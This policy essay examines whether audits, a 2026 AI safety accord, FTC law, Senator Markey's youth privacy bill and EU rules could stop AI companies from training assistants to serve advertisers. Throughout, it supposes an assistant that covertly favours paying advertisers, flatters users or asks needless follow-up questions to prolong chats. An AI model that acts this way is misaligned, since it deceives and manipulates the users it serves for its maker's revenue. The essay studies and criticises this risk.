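Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised outside audits in an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company is to set up internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee it all. The risks named are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.

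Advertising isn't among them. "Alignment" could cover a model that serves its maker's revenue at the user's expense, but the outside auditor assesses the controls the company has set up. If OpenAI hasn't set up a control on the use of ad data in training, the auditor has nothing to test.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that AI companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. OpenAI could add a rule to those standards that bars the use of advertising data in rewards and release decisions, which would give its auditor something to check. But the accord is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, and nothing obliges OpenAI to add the rule.

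Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. Bioweapons may be the right place to start, but an audit that tested ChatGPT for help with them and ignored what it recommends to a billion users would neglect those harms.

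### The wall between bankers and stock analysts

NYU Stern proposes that regulators require a strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and the teams that align the model. Wall Street has tried a similar separation. In the late 1990s, investment banks earned large fees from companies whose shares their analysts rated. In 2002, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, released emails in which Merrill Lynch analysts privately called a stock a "piece of junk" while the bank rated it highly.

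In April 2003, ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle with Spitzer, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and other regulators. Two more joined in 2004. The settlement required them to:

- give research its own management and its own budget, set without input from the bankers
- stop basing analysts' pay on investment banking revenue
- keep bankers out of decisions about which companies to cover
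- keep analysts out of sales pitches for banking business
- have legal or compliance staff present at most conversations between the two sides
- buy independent research for their customers for five years
- publish their analysts' ratings so that others could check them

These rules resemble a data bar, and they govern pay, budgets and meetings as well as the formal flow of data.

Ratings did change, but the settlement wasn't the only reason. Brad Barber and colleagues found that "buy" ratings fell from 74% of the total in mid-2000 to 42% in June 2003. Most of the fall came before the settlement could have had much effect, during a stock market crash and after new rules on disclosing ratings. A better test of the settlement is whether analysts still favoured their own bank's clients. Ohad Kadan and colleagues (2009) found that after the settlement, these clients were no more likely to get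 an optimistic rating from their own bank's analysts than from other analysts. But their bank's analysts were still reluctant to give them bad ratings, and ratings as a whole became less informative to investors.

Shane Corwin and colleagues (2017) compared banks that had signed the settlement with banks that hadn't. Bias towards clients fell substantially at the banks that had signed. It continued at the others, which had to follow new industry rules but were under no court order. This is a good reason to doubt that voluntary standards would be enough for AI companies. A company can also change a voluntary promise about ads without asking anyone, whereas the banks needed a judge's permission to change the settlement. In 2010, the banks and the SEC asked a judge to let analysts and bankers talk without a chaperone, and the judge refused.

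Economists could measure bankers' influence on analysts' ratings because they knew which companies were clients, what the ratings were, and how the shares performed afterward. The equivalent for an assistant would be a public list of advertisers and their campaign dates, and an archive of the assistant's answers. Stock analysis was also easier to separate from banking, because analysts' reports aren't built from bankers' conversations with clients, while a shared model may learn from chats on ad-supported plans.

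### A false promise under US law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, and it presumes that express claims matter to consumers' choices.

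"Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" is an express claim. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the FTC holds the company responsible for the false one. A Plus subscriber could easily take the sentence to cover training. So if OpenAI rewarded its shared model for earning ad revenue while making this promise, the FTC would have a good case, even if OpenAI argued that the promise concerns only the ad on the screen.

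The other promises would be harder to enforce. A company that says it optimizes for what is "most helpful" can argue that this is an opinion. The promise "We do not optimize for time spent" is precise, but the FTC would have to show that people understood it to cover return visits too.

Some advertiser bias would be illegal even if the company had made no promise. Wu and colleagues note that the FTC treats it as deceptive to present a ranking as objective without disclosing that payments affected it. In 2020 the agency settled with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans, over allegations that the site called its ratings objective while selling companies better positions. An assistant that favoured paying mattress companies and presented its choice as independent would be doing much the same thing. No comparable rule stops a company from making an assistant more flattering so that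 users see more ads.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for deception alone until the company is under an FTC order, but breaking an order can be very expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order on privacy. An order can also require a company to delete a model. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum had to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos, after the FTC alleged that it had misled people about how it used the photos. Subscribers might also sue under state law for part of what they paid, but OpenAI's US terms require individual arbitration for most disputes.

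The main difficulty is proof, because the evidence would be in reward definitions and internal messages. The FTC can demand documents in an investigation, and under Section 6(b) it can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it opened such a study of AI companion chatbots and asked about safety testing and personal data, as reported in eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. It also asked the companies that received orders, including OpenAI, how they make money from engagement. The FTC could use the same power to ask what ad-plan data enters the reward signal.

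### Senator Markey's letters and bill

Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked OpenAI in a letter of 22 January whether it has made or plans any advertising deal that would influence how it trains ChatGPT or what ChatGPT recommends (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He also asked it to commit not to make such deals without clear disclosure. His office lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI as the other recipients. A single senator can't compel an answer, and a company could truthfully answer no while still rewarding return visits from free users in training, because that doesn't require an agreement with any advertiser.

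Markey's U.S. Senate bill, the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), goes further, but only for minors. Its August text includes a finding that chatbot advertising may steer people "based on how the model was trained". If a company knows that a user is under 18, the bill would bar it from showing that user ads. It would also bar the company from configuring the chatbot to recommend a product to that user if a financial connection with the seller materially affects the recommendation. This second ban would apply even if no ad appeared. If OpenAI had trained a preference for advertisers into its shared weights, it would have to remove that preference for users it knew were under 18, and the simplest way might be to remove it for everyone.

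The bill would also ban "any form of solicitation of engagement" from minors, which might include a follow-up question whose only purpose is to prolong the chat. Companies couldn't train on minors' personal data, except to find and fix risks of harm, and couldn't punish employees who report violations. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce these rules. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 5 August, unanimously according to Senator Markey's office. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) notes that the committee first removed individuals' right to sue. The committee's vote doesn't make the bill law, and the bill wouldn't directly protect adult subscribers.

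### European rules

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims and search results that hide paid placement. It also lets courts and regulators require a company to produce evidence for a factual claim, and treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or inadequate. A regulator could therefore ask OpenAI to support its promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, without first having to prove that they do. To support it convincingly, OpenAI would need something like the comparison between two trained versions of the model.

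The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label ads and say who paid for them. Once the European Commission designates them, search engines and platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess how their algorithms and ad systems might harm users, and pay for a yearly independent audit. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. But the act was written for public platforms and lists of search results, and it is debatable how far these duties extend to a chatbot's private answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* considers it unclear whether either this act or the FTC's guidelines cover influence spread over many conversations.

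The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating training goals. It bans manipulative techniques only if they seriously distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, so the ban doesn't cover an unnecessary follow-up question. But the act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document the training process, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for", and the Commission's AI Office can demand to see this documentation. A company that counted return visits in its reward signal would have to record that or risk a fine for incomplete documentation. The public has no right to read the documentation, and the act doesn't forbid optimising for return visits.
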